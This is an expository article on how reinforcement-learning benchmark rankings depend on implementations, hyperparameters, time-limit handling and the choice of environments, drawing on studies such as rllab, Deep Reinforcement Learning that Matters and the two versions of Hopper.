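A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen hyperparameter values. Duan and colleagues picked the combination with the highest mean return minus its standard deviation, which penalizes settings that work only on some seeds. On tasks without a search, they tried the two winning combinations from the same category and reported the better result. Papoudakis and colleagues used a single winning combination for every other task in the same environment. Their final runs took 138,916 CPU hours, excluding the search, or almost 16 years on one processor core.

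### Simple methods against newer ones

The best algorithms in the rllab comparison were TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and TNPG (truncated natural policy gradient). Both limit how far one update can change the policy, as PPO later did. But REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, also did well. It outscored DDPG, an off-policy algorithm from 2015, on six of the seven locomotion tasks. On Hopper, for example, REINFORCE averaged 714 and DDPG 267. The exception was HalfCheetah, where DDPG had the highest score of any algorithm, 2,149, though its standard deviation over the five seeds was 703.

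The design probably made DDPG look worse than it was. Duan and colleagues used its published settings, apart from rescaling the rewards, but tuned most of the other algorithms with a grid search. The score is also an average over all of training, so slow starts and temporary collapses lower it, and DDPG's policy sometimes got much worse during training. On the Walker task, REINFORCE tended to learn to jump forward and fall over, and it scored 507, compared with 1,383 for TNPG.

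The rllab comparison also included two algorithms that don't compute gradients. The cross-entropy method (CEM) tries random changes to the network's weights, keeps the changes that earned the most reward, and samples new ones around them. CMA-ES also tracks which weights should change together. CEM beat CMA-ES on all five basic tasks. CMA-ES ran out of memory on the full humanoid, so it has no score there. Neither came close to TRPO on the locomotion tasks, so CEM's success shows mainly that the basic tasks are easy enough for a crude search.

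Atari researchers had a similar surprise with exploration. The usual simple method is the occasional random action, which researchers call ε-greedy. More recent methods add a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta\, r_{\text{int}}$$

Here $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the game's reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is its weight. The pseudo-count method estimates $\hat{N}(s)$, roughly how often the agent has already seen a screen like $s$, and gives a bonus of $\hat{N}(s)^{-1/2}$. The bonus therefore falls from 1 at a count of 1 to 0.1 at a count of 100. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. It uses the prediction error as the bonus, since the error tends to be large on unfamiliar screens. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) uses the error in predicting what the agent's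 actions will lead to.

Researchers had mostly developed these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few rewards. Published scores on it rose from 6,600 in 2016 to 14,000 in 2018, but the agents that achieved those scores used different learning algorithms and different amounts of data. The RND agent trained on 1.97 billion frames and the pseudo-count agent on 100 million.

Taïga and colleagues tested every exploration method with the same agent and 200 million frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and two versions of the older pseudo-count bonus all reached about 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. On six other games with sparse rewards, no bonus was visibly better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy scored much higher. Over all 60 games, the bonuses raised the score on a few games and lowered it by about as much on others. Noisy Networks, which add random noise to the network's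 weights and use no bonus, gave the most consistent improvement, though they did worse than the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge.

The choice of tuning game might have caused this, since Taïga and colleagues had followed the usual practice of tuning each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. They therefore retuned RND and one version of pseudo-counts on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Qbert and Breakout. Scores rose on those five games, but the bonuses still brought little benefit on the rest. The choice of tuning game alone therefore probably does not explain the result, at least for these two methods.

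The study tested only RND's bonus, according to its workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). The researchers left out other techniques from the RND paper that had been critical to its final score, so the complete RND system could do better.

Researchers had labelled the six other games "hard exploration games" because DQN with ε-greedy failed on them. In the study, Rainbow with ε-greedy does as well on these games as Rainbow with an exploration bonus, so some of the progress that researchers had credited to exploration may have come from better learning algorithms.

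### When more experience does not help

Taïga and colleagues extended training on the sparse-reward games from 200 million frames to 1 billion, and none of the methods benefited. This suggests that the bonuses were not held back by too little training.

Model-based algorithms have shown a similar plateau. These algorithms learn to predict how the environment responds to actions, then use the predictions to choose actions or to practise on imagined experience. In July 2019, researchers published a benchmark of these algorithms with unified settings, including environments with added noise. They named three problems. The first, the "dynamics bottleneck", is a plateau in which more data stops improving the agent. The other two are choosing how many steps ahead to plan and whether to end an episode early, for example when a robot falls.

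Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Planning with Exploration* that the bottleneck comes mainly from errors in estimating the reward of a planned sequence of actions. They derive an upper bound on this error and conclude that the agent can reduce the error by exploring more. An algorithm they built on this idea eased the bottleneck in their experiments. If they are right, the plateau reported in 2019 is partly due to agents not gathering the right data, and learned models need not stop improving at that point. An independent comparison would be more convincing, though, because the researchers tested their own method.

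### Leaders that change with the task

The multi-agent comparison has some of the largest reversals. The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. IQL does this with Q-learning and IPPO with PPO. MAPPO adds a critic that sees information from the whole team during training, although each agent still acts on its own observations. VDN and QMIX split the team's value among the agents. VDN assumes a plain sum:

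$$Q_{\text{team}} = Q_1 + Q_2 + \dots + Q_n$$

QMIX replaces the sum with a small network, so it can represent more complicated relations between the agents.

Papoudakis and colleagues tested these methods on battles from the video game StarCraft, on grids where agents gather food together, and on a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and return shelves, among other tasks. Some of the returns are:

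| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, "MMM2" battle | 13.69 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 18.49 | 18.40 |
| StarCraft, "3s_vs_5z" battle | 21.15 | 19.36 | 18.17 | 19.03 | 16.04 |
| Food gathering, 15 × 15 grid, four agents, three items | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Tiny warehouse, four robots | 0.72 | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

VDN and QMIX lead on the first battle but learn almost nothing in the warehouse. IQL, the simplest of the Q-learning methods, has the highest return of all nine algorithms on the second battle. IPPO is close to the best on several tasks even though its agents do not share their observations.

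Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the warehouse result to sparse rewards. A robot earns nothing until it delivers a requested shelf, so the team's value is nearly always close to zero and there is little to divide among the agents. That seems plausible, but shorter training could also explain some of the failures. In the warehouse, the on-policy algorithms trained for 40 million steps and the off-policy ones for 4 million, to allow for their reuse of old data. Four of the five algorithms that failed there (IQL, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG) are off-policy, so they had a tenth as many steps in which to find a reward. Reusing old data cannot make up for this if the data contain no rewards. Shorter training cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the fifth algorithm, COMA, is on-policy and failed despite training for the full 40 million steps.

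*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) builds on the same codebase and adds more cooperative environments, including some where the agents see images. Many algorithms reputed to be the best on StarCraft and simulated football did worse than standard baselines on some of these tasks. This supports the earlier finding that success in StarCraft is a poor predictor of success on other cooperative tasks.

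In offline learning, some methods rank first on one kind of dataset and score zero on another. Tarasov and colleagues group their 30 datasets into four families: nine with walking robots, three where a ball rolls through a maze, six where a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and 12 with a robot hand. The table gives normalised scores for seven of the ten methods. The last column is an average that gives each family equal weight, which Tarasov and colleagues do not report.

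| Method | Walking robots | Ball in maze | Robot in maze | Robot hand | Mean of 30 datasets | Mean of four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 96.8 | 78.4 | 59.4 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| AWAC | 79.4 | 121.9 | 18.6 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| IQL (offline) | 81.6 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 141.3 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 44.2 | 59.3 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 43.7 | 48.6 |
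| Behavioural cloning | 50.4 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 29.2 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 33.7 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 37.6 | 41.0 |

(The offline IQL, implicit Q-learning, has nothing to do with the multi-agent algorithm of the same name.)

EDAC has the highest average score on the walking robots and SAC-N has the highest on the ball mazes, but both score zero on every dataset where a robot has to walk through a maze. A researcher who tested only on walking robots, as is common, would recommend EDAC without discovering that it fails on these mazes.

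Tarasov and colleagues note that recent papers often leave out AWAC, which dates from 2020, yet its overall average is level with that of the newer IQL. Behavioural cloning, which only copies the actions in the data, averages slightly higher than CQL across all 30 datasets, but 12 of those involve the robot hand, where CQL scores almost nothing. Weighting each family of datasets equally puts CQL well ahead. ReBRAC leads on both averages. It is Tarasov and colleagues' own algorithm, published in 2023 and added to the library afterwards, so they may have known more about setting it up than about setting up the others.

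All of these rankings leave out tasks that no algorithm could do. On the four rllab tasks that combine movement with a search for food or a goal, every algorithm did badly, even after extensive tuning. On three of the four, every algorithm that produced a score got exactly zero, so a benchmark made only of such tasks could not rank the algorithms.

### The same code with other settings

Dopamine shows that changing the settings can change the ranking of algorithms even when the code stays fixed. Castro and colleagues ran their four algorithms on two games, once with the settings from each algorithm's original paper and once with a uniform set. The uniform set turns on sticky actions, ends an episode when the game is over instead of when the player loses a life, and gives all four the same schedule for random actions. On Space Invaders the ranking stayed about the same. On Seaquest, C51 led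 by a large margin with the published settings, while IQN led from early in training with the uniform ones.

Because so many settings changed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered or which ranking of the algorithms is right. The published settings let each algorithm run as its inventors intended, but in somewhat different games and conditions. The uniform settings remove those differences but may suit one algorithm better than another. Castro and colleagues say they wanted a consistent baseline and did not try to find the best settings.

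Settings that work well in one implementation can also fail in another. When Tarasov and colleagues ran their PyTorch versions of IQL and CQL with settings from reference versions written in JAX, the results were sometimes much worse, for instance for IQL on the Hopper datasets. CQL needed a lot of tuning in each family. It worked in the robot mazes only with five hidden layers in its critic, and that depth worsened its results elsewhere.

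### Pooling runs from many codebases

Software for running such comparisons is still uncommon. In *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, Liu and David (2026) analysed 18 widely used packages, about half of them collections of environments. Only one, BenchMARL, had a separate component for running different algorithms on a shared base configuration. Most researchers who want a controlled comparison have to organise it themselves and pay for all the runs.

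One alternative is to collect runs that other people have already made. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public store of about 25,000 runs from 12 libraries, including CleanRL, Stable Baselines3 and OpenAI Baselines. The runs took 72,000 hours in total, or more than eight years. The paper has more than 30 authors, and anyone can add to the store.

The store's main advantage is its raw data. A paper usually prints a smoothed average curve, from which readers cannot recover the individual runs. The store keeps each run's return throughout training, internal measures such as the algorithm's losses, and memory and processor use. It also keeps each run's full settings, exact software versions, and starting command, including the seed. Researchers can therefore apply a new statistic to old runs, or examine a collapsed run that an average would hide. They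 can also measure how far two versions of PPO differ, because the store holds several implementations of the same algorithm.

Pooled runs come from different codebases, so a gap between PPO from one library and DQN from another may reflect differences in implementation. Huang and colleagues warn that libraries record different measurements and can give the same measurement different names. Contributors also choose which runs to include, so popular algorithms on popular environments have many runs, while other combinations may have none. No common rule governs how much tuning went into each result. The 25,000 runs are therefore a large archive of separate results, whereas SLM Lab's 2019 runs form a single experiment.

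A user can regain much of the experimental control by staying within one library. Huang and colleagues did this to test what happens when PPO's critic learns from observed rewards alone, instead of the usual blend of observed rewards and its own later estimates. They took existing PPO runs from Stable Baselines3, retrieved the exact code behind them, changed that one part and trained the new version three times on each of 15 environments. The change made PPO worse on the seven Atari games and made little difference on the eight control tasks. They needed only 45 new runs because the store already held the original PPO runs.

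## What shared code controls and what it does not

Keng and colleagues built SLM Lab partly because differences between separate programs can distort a comparison of algorithms. Experiments since 2017 strongly support this concern, but they also show that a gap between two algorithms in one codebase can shrink, grow or reverse in another.

### One algorithm, several programs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compares three public implementations of TRPO, the predecessor of PPO: the inventors' original code, rllab and OpenAI Baselines. All three used the same hyperparameters and five seeds, with 2 million steps per run. The table shows mean returns and standard errors, and adds PPO from OpenAI Baselines.

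| Program | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,201 ± 323 | 2,790 ± 62 |

Comparing PPO with TRPO on HalfCheetah is more misleading within OpenAI Baselines than against the original TRPO code. The Baselines version of TRPO has the highest TRPO score on Hopper but the lowest on HalfCheetah, where PPO beats it by almost 2,000 points. PPO beats the original TRPO code there by only 262 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference.

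Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between 1,939 and 205, which is about six times its standard error. Five seeds do leave some room for chance. When Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of one TRPO program into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The programs being compared also differed in details that the common hyperparameters did not cover, such as the optimiser for the value estimates. Three DDPG programs also had widely different scores on HalfCheetah, at 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573.

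In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with five seeds each, or 1,400 runs, using nearly the same settings as the PPO paper. In three of the libraries (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines), half of the runs beat a professional human tester. In the other two, RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. Tianshou's developers traced its poor results to a misleading code example in its repository. Users who copied that example would have got a weak PPO even if the algorithm's own code was sound.

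The three better libraries were about equal over the whole suite, but their scores differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5% level, about three games would show a significant difference by chance, so some of the nine differences may not be real.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study that had recommended settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah, using a different implementation. Two of the three recommended settings lost their advantage. The largest network no longer beat a smaller one, and unscaled rewards no longer beat scaled ones. Hundal and colleagues call these results "flipped", but both comparisons ended in ties, not reversals. Five seeds on one task also can't show that the settings are equally good.

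In a benchmark, the ranking of the algorithms matters more than their exact scores. Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether the ranking stays the same when the library changes. The thesis covers PPO, SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two value estimates to avoid overrating actions. Janssens trained all three in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL on eight MuJoCo tasks, with four sets of hyperparameters and five seeds, for 1,440 runs in total.

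With the original papers' settings, 38.9% of the results agreed with the published scores, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better. Newer versions of the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The algorithms mostly ranked in the same order when all three libraries used the same hyperparameters, with exceptions mainly on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, the order arguably changed in half of the comparisons.

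This is fairly good news for benchmarks in one codebase, because it suggests that a ranking from one well-maintained library will often hold in another if the settings are the same. But the evidence is limited, because Janssens gives no numerical measure of how well the rankings agree, and three algorithms can be ranked in only six ways.

### Where PPO's lead over TRPO came from

Besides PPO's clipped objective, the standard PPO program in OpenAI Baselines contains nine additions that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. They include rescaling observations and rewards, starting the networks from specially chosen weights, lowering the learning rate during training and limiting how fast the value estimates can change. Researchers widely credited PPO's advantage over TRPO to the clipped objective, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy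 Gradients* (2020) that most of the additions would work equally well with TRPO. They trained both algorithms with and without the additions, using at least 80 agents for each average.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

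The usual comparison is between PPO with the additions and TRPO without them. PPO then scores 501 points higher on Walker2d, 470 higher on Hopper and 220 higher on Humanoid.

How much of this lead comes from the additions depends on which change is made first. On Walker2d, adding them to TRPO raises the score by 259 points, and then switching to PPO raises it by another 242. Switching to PPO first lowers the score by 56 points, and the additions then raise it by 557. Averaged over the two orders, the additions account for 408 of the 501 points on Walker2d and 397 of the 470 on Hopper. On Humanoid they account for 288 points, more than the whole lead, because switching from TRPO to PPO lowers the score by 68 points on average.

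The table also shows what a shared codebase can and cannot do. Write $S(a,c)$ for the score of algorithm $a$ in codebase $c$. A comparison in one codebase measures

$$D(c) = S(\text{PPO},c) - S(\text{TRPO},c)$$

Here both algorithms have the same surrounding code $c$, but $D$ can still change with $c$. On Humanoid, PPO wins by 88 points when neither algorithm has the additions and loses by 224 when both do, although both comparisons are fair in the sense that they treat the algorithms the same.

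Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the additions matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and their results support this. Their further claim that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once both have the same additions seems too strong, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two Humanoid scores with additions are far apart (785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1,083 for TRPO). Some of TRPO's advantage there may come from tuning. They searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO but took PPO's from OpenAI Baselines. They also gave TRPO a schedule that changes its limit on policy updates during training.

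They then removed the clipping, which was supposed to explain PPO's success, and searched for the best additions to use in its place. This version scored 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, close to ordinary PPO. On Walker2d it scored 2,867, which is 425 points lower than ordinary PPO.

### Defaults that suit one algorithm

Giving every algorithm in a codebase the same default settings can make a comparison unfair. Henderson and colleagues varied the size of the policy network in OpenAI Baselines. With two hidden layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and TRPO scored 2,828. With layers of 400 and 300 units, PPO scored 61 and TRPO scored 2,909. On HalfCheetah, the larger network raised DDPG's score from 4,198 to 5,579 and lowered PPO's from 2,201 to −1,180. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or clipping limit to work with the larger network.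 If so, a benchmark that used the larger network for every algorithm and changed nothing else would greatly underestimate PPO.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied such settings on a much larger scale in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, building more than 50 choices into one on-policy program and training over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Picking every setting at random produced agents that barely learned, so the team sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping everything else close to PPO's defaults. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 20 random configurations.

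Some choices that papers rarely mention had large effects. Starting the last layer of the policy network with smaller weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling the value estimates was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but made the results on Walker2d significantly worse, so no single default suits every task. A shared default can't suit every algorithm equally either, since plain REINFORCE has no value estimates to rescale.

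The two studies also disagree about activation functions, which transform the output of each unit in a network. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh worked best and ReLU worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues found that ReLU or a variant of it usually worked best. The rest of the program presumably affects which function works best. If so, neither study can supply a default that is right for every codebase.

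Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared six formulas for updating the policy. PPO's formula did best on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. But the settings that this experiment did not vary were close to PPO's defaults, and some of the other formulas were not used as their inventors intended. V-trace was designed for training spread over many machines, and V-MPO ran without its own limit on policy changes because the study tested such limits in a separate experiment. They warn that they did not aim to show that one formula is better in general. Their result is a good reason to use PPO's formula in a program that otherwise resembles PPO, but it is weaker evidence against V-MPO as its inventors described it.

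Such adaptations are common. According to Janssens, all three libraries in the thesis implement a later version of SAC, which drops the separate network for state values and adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus during training. None of them scales the rewards as the original did. TorchRL's version also takes 1,000 steps and then makes 1,000 updates, instead of alternating between the two. A benchmark score for "SAC" therefore measures one version of the algorithm, which may perform better or worse than the original.

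### When a time limit counts as the end

The treatment of time limits is a good example of how a small detail affects learning. Many of the robot tasks stop after 1,000 steps even if the robot is still walking. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the correct handling of termination and truncation as two targets $y$ for the value estimate of the current state. After termination, such as a fall, the target is

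$$y = r$$

On an ordinary step, and also when time runs out, the target should include the estimated value $\hat V$ of the next state $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma \hat V(s')$$

Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, and the discount factor is 0.99. If it never falls, the value of standing upright is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Now suppose the robot earns its usual point at step 1,000 and is still upright when the time limit ends the episode. The correct target for that step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but a program that treats the time limit as a fall uses a target of 1.

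One wrong target per episode may seem harmless. But the robot usually can't observe how much time is left, so the network can't tell the last upright posture from all the earlier ones. In the simplest case, where every upright posture looks the same, the wrong target applies in one update out of $T$, where $T$ is the time limit. The estimate then settles at the value that satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.99\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)V$$

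| Time limit (steps) | Estimated value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 100 |
| 200 | 67 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 100 |

The error is large for short time limits and small for long ones, and the experiments follow the same pattern. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that correct handling made no visible difference on their robots, where the limit was 1,000 steps. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes, with ten seeds, and tested it in episodes of up to a million steps. PPO did much better with the correct target, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps even when training episodes lasted only 200. The correct target also gave a very large advantage on a task of pushing a cube to a series of targets, where training episodes lasted 50 steps.

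The short target, $y = r$, is correct when the time limit is part of the task itself. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observations. With this change, the Hopper robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained a little distance, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued.

### Errors in shared code

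The time-limit error probably affects the ranking of algorithms even when all of them share it. Pardo and colleagues tested the error with Q-learning on a small grid, where the agent learned from a replay memory and episodes stopped after 200 steps. With the error, performance got much worse as the memory grew, whereas with the correct target, the size of the memory made almost no difference. They explain that the states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so the old time-limit steps in the memory no longer match its behaviour.

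DQN and SAC also use replay memories, so the same mistake could harm them more than it harms A2C and PPO. SLM Lab had this error until version 5, and it may have lowered SAC's 2019 robot scores more than PPO's. However, an experiment on a small grid is weak evidence for an effect on simulated robots.

Errors can also make an on-policy algorithm look worse. *Convergence Benchmark Results* compares a library called rlox with Stable Baselines3. On Hopper, PPO scored 628 and SAC 3,291 in rlox, while PPO scored 3,577 and SAC 3,170 in Stable Baselines3. A benchmark run only in rlox would therefore have put SAC far ahead of PPO, although PPO is slightly ahead in Stable Baselines3.

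The developers blame PPO's low score on the time-limit error and on mistakes in rescaling observations and rewards. They may be right, but each score comes from a single seed, and they had not repeated the runs after fixing the code. They also don't say whether SAC had the time-limit error. On Walker2d, the faulty PPO scored 5,007, higher than the 4,384 scored by the Stable Baselines3 version.

Experts on implementation details make such mistakes too. Engstrom and colleagues thank Chloe Hsu for finding a bug in their first implementation of PPO and TRPO.

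### Checking against the original code

Henderson and colleagues recommend that anyone who reimplements an algorithm check that the new version matches the results of the original code. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this for PPO by setting every choice in their program as in OpenAI Baselines, and they got scores similar to those in the PPO paper. Such a check can catch serious errors, such as the one that left PPO with 628 points on Hopper. It provides little evidence about the other algorithms in the program, which need their own checks.

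A new program can also match the original because it has copied the original's flaws. OpenAI Baselines contains the original PPO code, which let Atari episodes run for more than 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped every episode at 108,000. On Atlantis, where a good player can survive for a very long time, the original code scored 2,088,141 points, Stable Baselines3 scored 881,192 and CleanRL scored 946,388. When Hundal and colleagues gave the original code the same limit, its score fell to 848,218. A developer trying to reproduce the score of 2 million would have had to remove the standard limit, and might otherwise have spent weeks looking for a bug in a correct program.

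It isn't always clear what counts as a flaw in an implementation. The original PPO code limits changes in the value estimates, which the PPO paper does not mention. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this limit lowered scores on their robot tasks at every setting they tried. Programmers will include the limit if they work from the code but not if they work from the paper, and they can reasonably call the result PPO either way.

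Similar average scores can also hide differences on individual games. The three libraries had similar averages over 56 games but differed on some of them. Old software can make published scores harder to check. Janssens had trouble running the original MuJoCo versions on the university's computers and used newer ones, so a mismatch with a published score could come from a change in the task or from the algorithm.

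A developer can learn more by changing one detail at a time and training again than by comparing final scores. Hundal and colleagues did this for three differences between the better PPO libraries. Giving all the libraries the same episode limit removed the significant differences on three of the nine games, including Atlantis. Turning off gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) in all three libraries made no difference, and neither did turning off the averaging of updates across processes in OpenAI Baselines. The differences on the other six games remained unexplained. After Hundal and colleagues reported these results, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found that differences in how the libraries handle time limits and clip value estimates might also be responsible.

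## Choosing the environments

Even with correct code and sensible settings, the ranking of algorithms depends on which environments are in the suite. Designers have usually picked environments that were available, popular or needed little compute. An average over such a suite shows which algorithm did best on those environments, but it may be poor evidence of how the algorithms would rank on others.

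### What an average can estimate

Suppose a city wants to know how well an algorithm would control its traffic lights. If intersection $i$ has weight $p_i$ (how common or important it is) and the algorithm scores $s_i$ there, the city wants to know

$$S = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

Testing every intersection may be impractical. But if researchers draw a few dozen at random according to the weights, the average over that sample is an unbiased estimate of $S$, with a margin of error they can calculate. Without a random draw, they have no such guarantee. Most reinforcement-learning suites don't have a defined population to draw from. For example, there is no list of all robot tasks from which Hopper and Ant could have been drawn.

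The original Atari suite came closer than most to a random sample from a defined set of environments. Bellemare and colleagues started with the 381 games that Wikipedia listed in 2012. They kept the 123 that had their own page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others drawn at random from the 123. The average over the 50 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the 123. Testing on separate games also revealed a weakness in one method, which tried to detect objects on the screen. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

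Few people care about 123 old console games for their own sake. The games' independent origin removes one source of bias, an advantage that *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) also stresses, but it doesn't show how a score on Breakout relates to performance in a warehouse.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared about 55 models on every possible choice of four tasks from an eight-task language benchmark. Across the 70 subsets, six different models came first. They add that reinforcement-learning researchers have more freedom than language researchers to choose their own tasks, and so more opportunity to pick tasks that suit their method. Omi and colleagues found that even random subsets of 10 to 15 tasks from a reinforcement-learning suite had a different winner from the full suite about 20–25% of the time.

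### Two robots called Hopper

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Two popular libraries, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, each have a version of it that runs on the MuJoCo simulator. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether the two versions lead to the same conclusions about algorithms.

The robots are similar, but the DeepMind version has one more link in its torso and one more joint to control. Its reward is between 0 and 1 per step, whereas the Gym version gives a bonus for staying upright and another for moving forward, minus a small penalty for using large forces. A fall ends the episode in Gym, but in the DeepMind version the episode continues to 1,000 steps and a fallen robot gets no reward.

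Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC and two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds. They also tried the Gym robot with the rule about falls switched off.

| Algorithm | Gym | Gym, falls do not end the episode | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | learns the task | about the same | struggles |
| ALM | level with SAC or better | about the same | no reward |
| MBPO | level with SAC or better | struggles | no reward |

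A researcher who tested only in Gym would conclude that the model-based algorithms are at least as good as SAC, but one who used only the DeepMind robot would conclude that they don't work. The rule about falls explains some of MBPO's trouble but not ALM's, since ALM did about as well in Gym without the rule.

The three algorithms came from three different codebases, so the gaps between them may partly come from differences in the code. But each algorithm kept its own code when the robot changed, so the difference between the columns comes from the environment. The settings are a more serious concern because they came from the original papers or standard implementations, and all the algorithms were first published with results on the Gym robot. Voelcker and colleagues report that moderate tuning did not rescue MBPO or ALM, though a larger search might have. They also note that TD-MPC2, a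 newer model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind Hopper, so not all model-based algorithms fail there.

A further test used DIAYN, an algorithm that ignores the task's reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. In its original paper, DIAYN taught the Gym Hopper a variety of movements. In the DeepMind version, it mostly taught the robot to drop into a distinctive pose and stay there. Poses are easy to tell apart, and the DeepMind version, unlike Gym's, doesn't end an episode when the robot falls. Gym's rule about falls had therefore contributed to the variety of movements in the original paper, which readers would naturally credit to the algorithm.

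These could be considered two different tasks, and Voelcker and colleagues accept that the observations and actions differ. But they argue that researchers choose environments by labels such as "legged robot" and expect the results to carry over. Their experiment shows that the label "Hopper" is not enough to justify that expectation. They would like researchers to group environments by measured properties instead, such as the "effective horizon", which another group developed to measure how hard exploration is in Atari games.

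### Testing a whole family of tasks

A standard environment also fixes many parameters that the task's name doesn't specify. CartPole, for instance, has one pole length, one cart mass and one strength of gravity. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined how varying these parameters affects the ranking of algorithms.

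Each of three control tasks has a family of instances that combine several values of each property. For CartPole, four pole lengths, four pole masses, four cart masses, three force levels and three strengths of gravity make 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 instances. Each instance has its own separately trained policy, so the benchmark tests whether an algorithm can learn each version, not whether one policy can handle all of them. The family score weights all instances equally.

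| Task | Instances | Ranking on the standard instance | Ranking over the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 576 | four-way tie | PPO, TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| HalfCheetah | 120 | SAC, TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, TRPO, TD3, PPO |

Jayawardana and colleagues tested PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS (a form of random search over the policy's weights) on the standard CartPole and on a family of variants. All four algorithms got a perfect score on the standard version. Across the family, PPO solved 61% of the instances optimally and TRPO 56%, while DQN and ARS did much worse. All four struggled on nearly 17% of the instances, some of which may be close to impossible because the family includes heavy carts with very weak motors.

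The traffic-light experiment is closer to a real decision. The researchers took six controllers from an existing benchmark and compared their scores on one intersection in Ingolstadt with their scores on 164 intersections in Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type is. Four of the controllers use reinforcement learning. The other two are a tuned fixed timer and a rule called max pressure, which picks the next green light from the amount of traffic waiting. The score is the average delay per vehicle, rescaled against an untuned fixed timer, so lower is better. The learning controller IPPO scored 0.84 on the single intersection. Over the 164, it scored 1.7, the worst of the six, and both non-learning controllers beat all four learning ones.

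Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that reinforcement learning is unsuitable for traffic lights. The single intersection is also in a different country from the other 164, so the comparison changes both the number of intersections and the city. Even so, a city that relied on the first score would have chosen a controller that did badly almost everywhere else.

They also tested what this means for suites by forming every possible suite with one instance each of pendulum, HalfCheetah and mountain car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

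| Algorithm | Suites where it came first | Suites where it came last | Rank with the standard instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43% | 10% | 1 |
| TRPO | 26% | 18% | 2 |
| PPO | 19% | 24% | 3 |
| TD3 | 12% | 48% | 4 |

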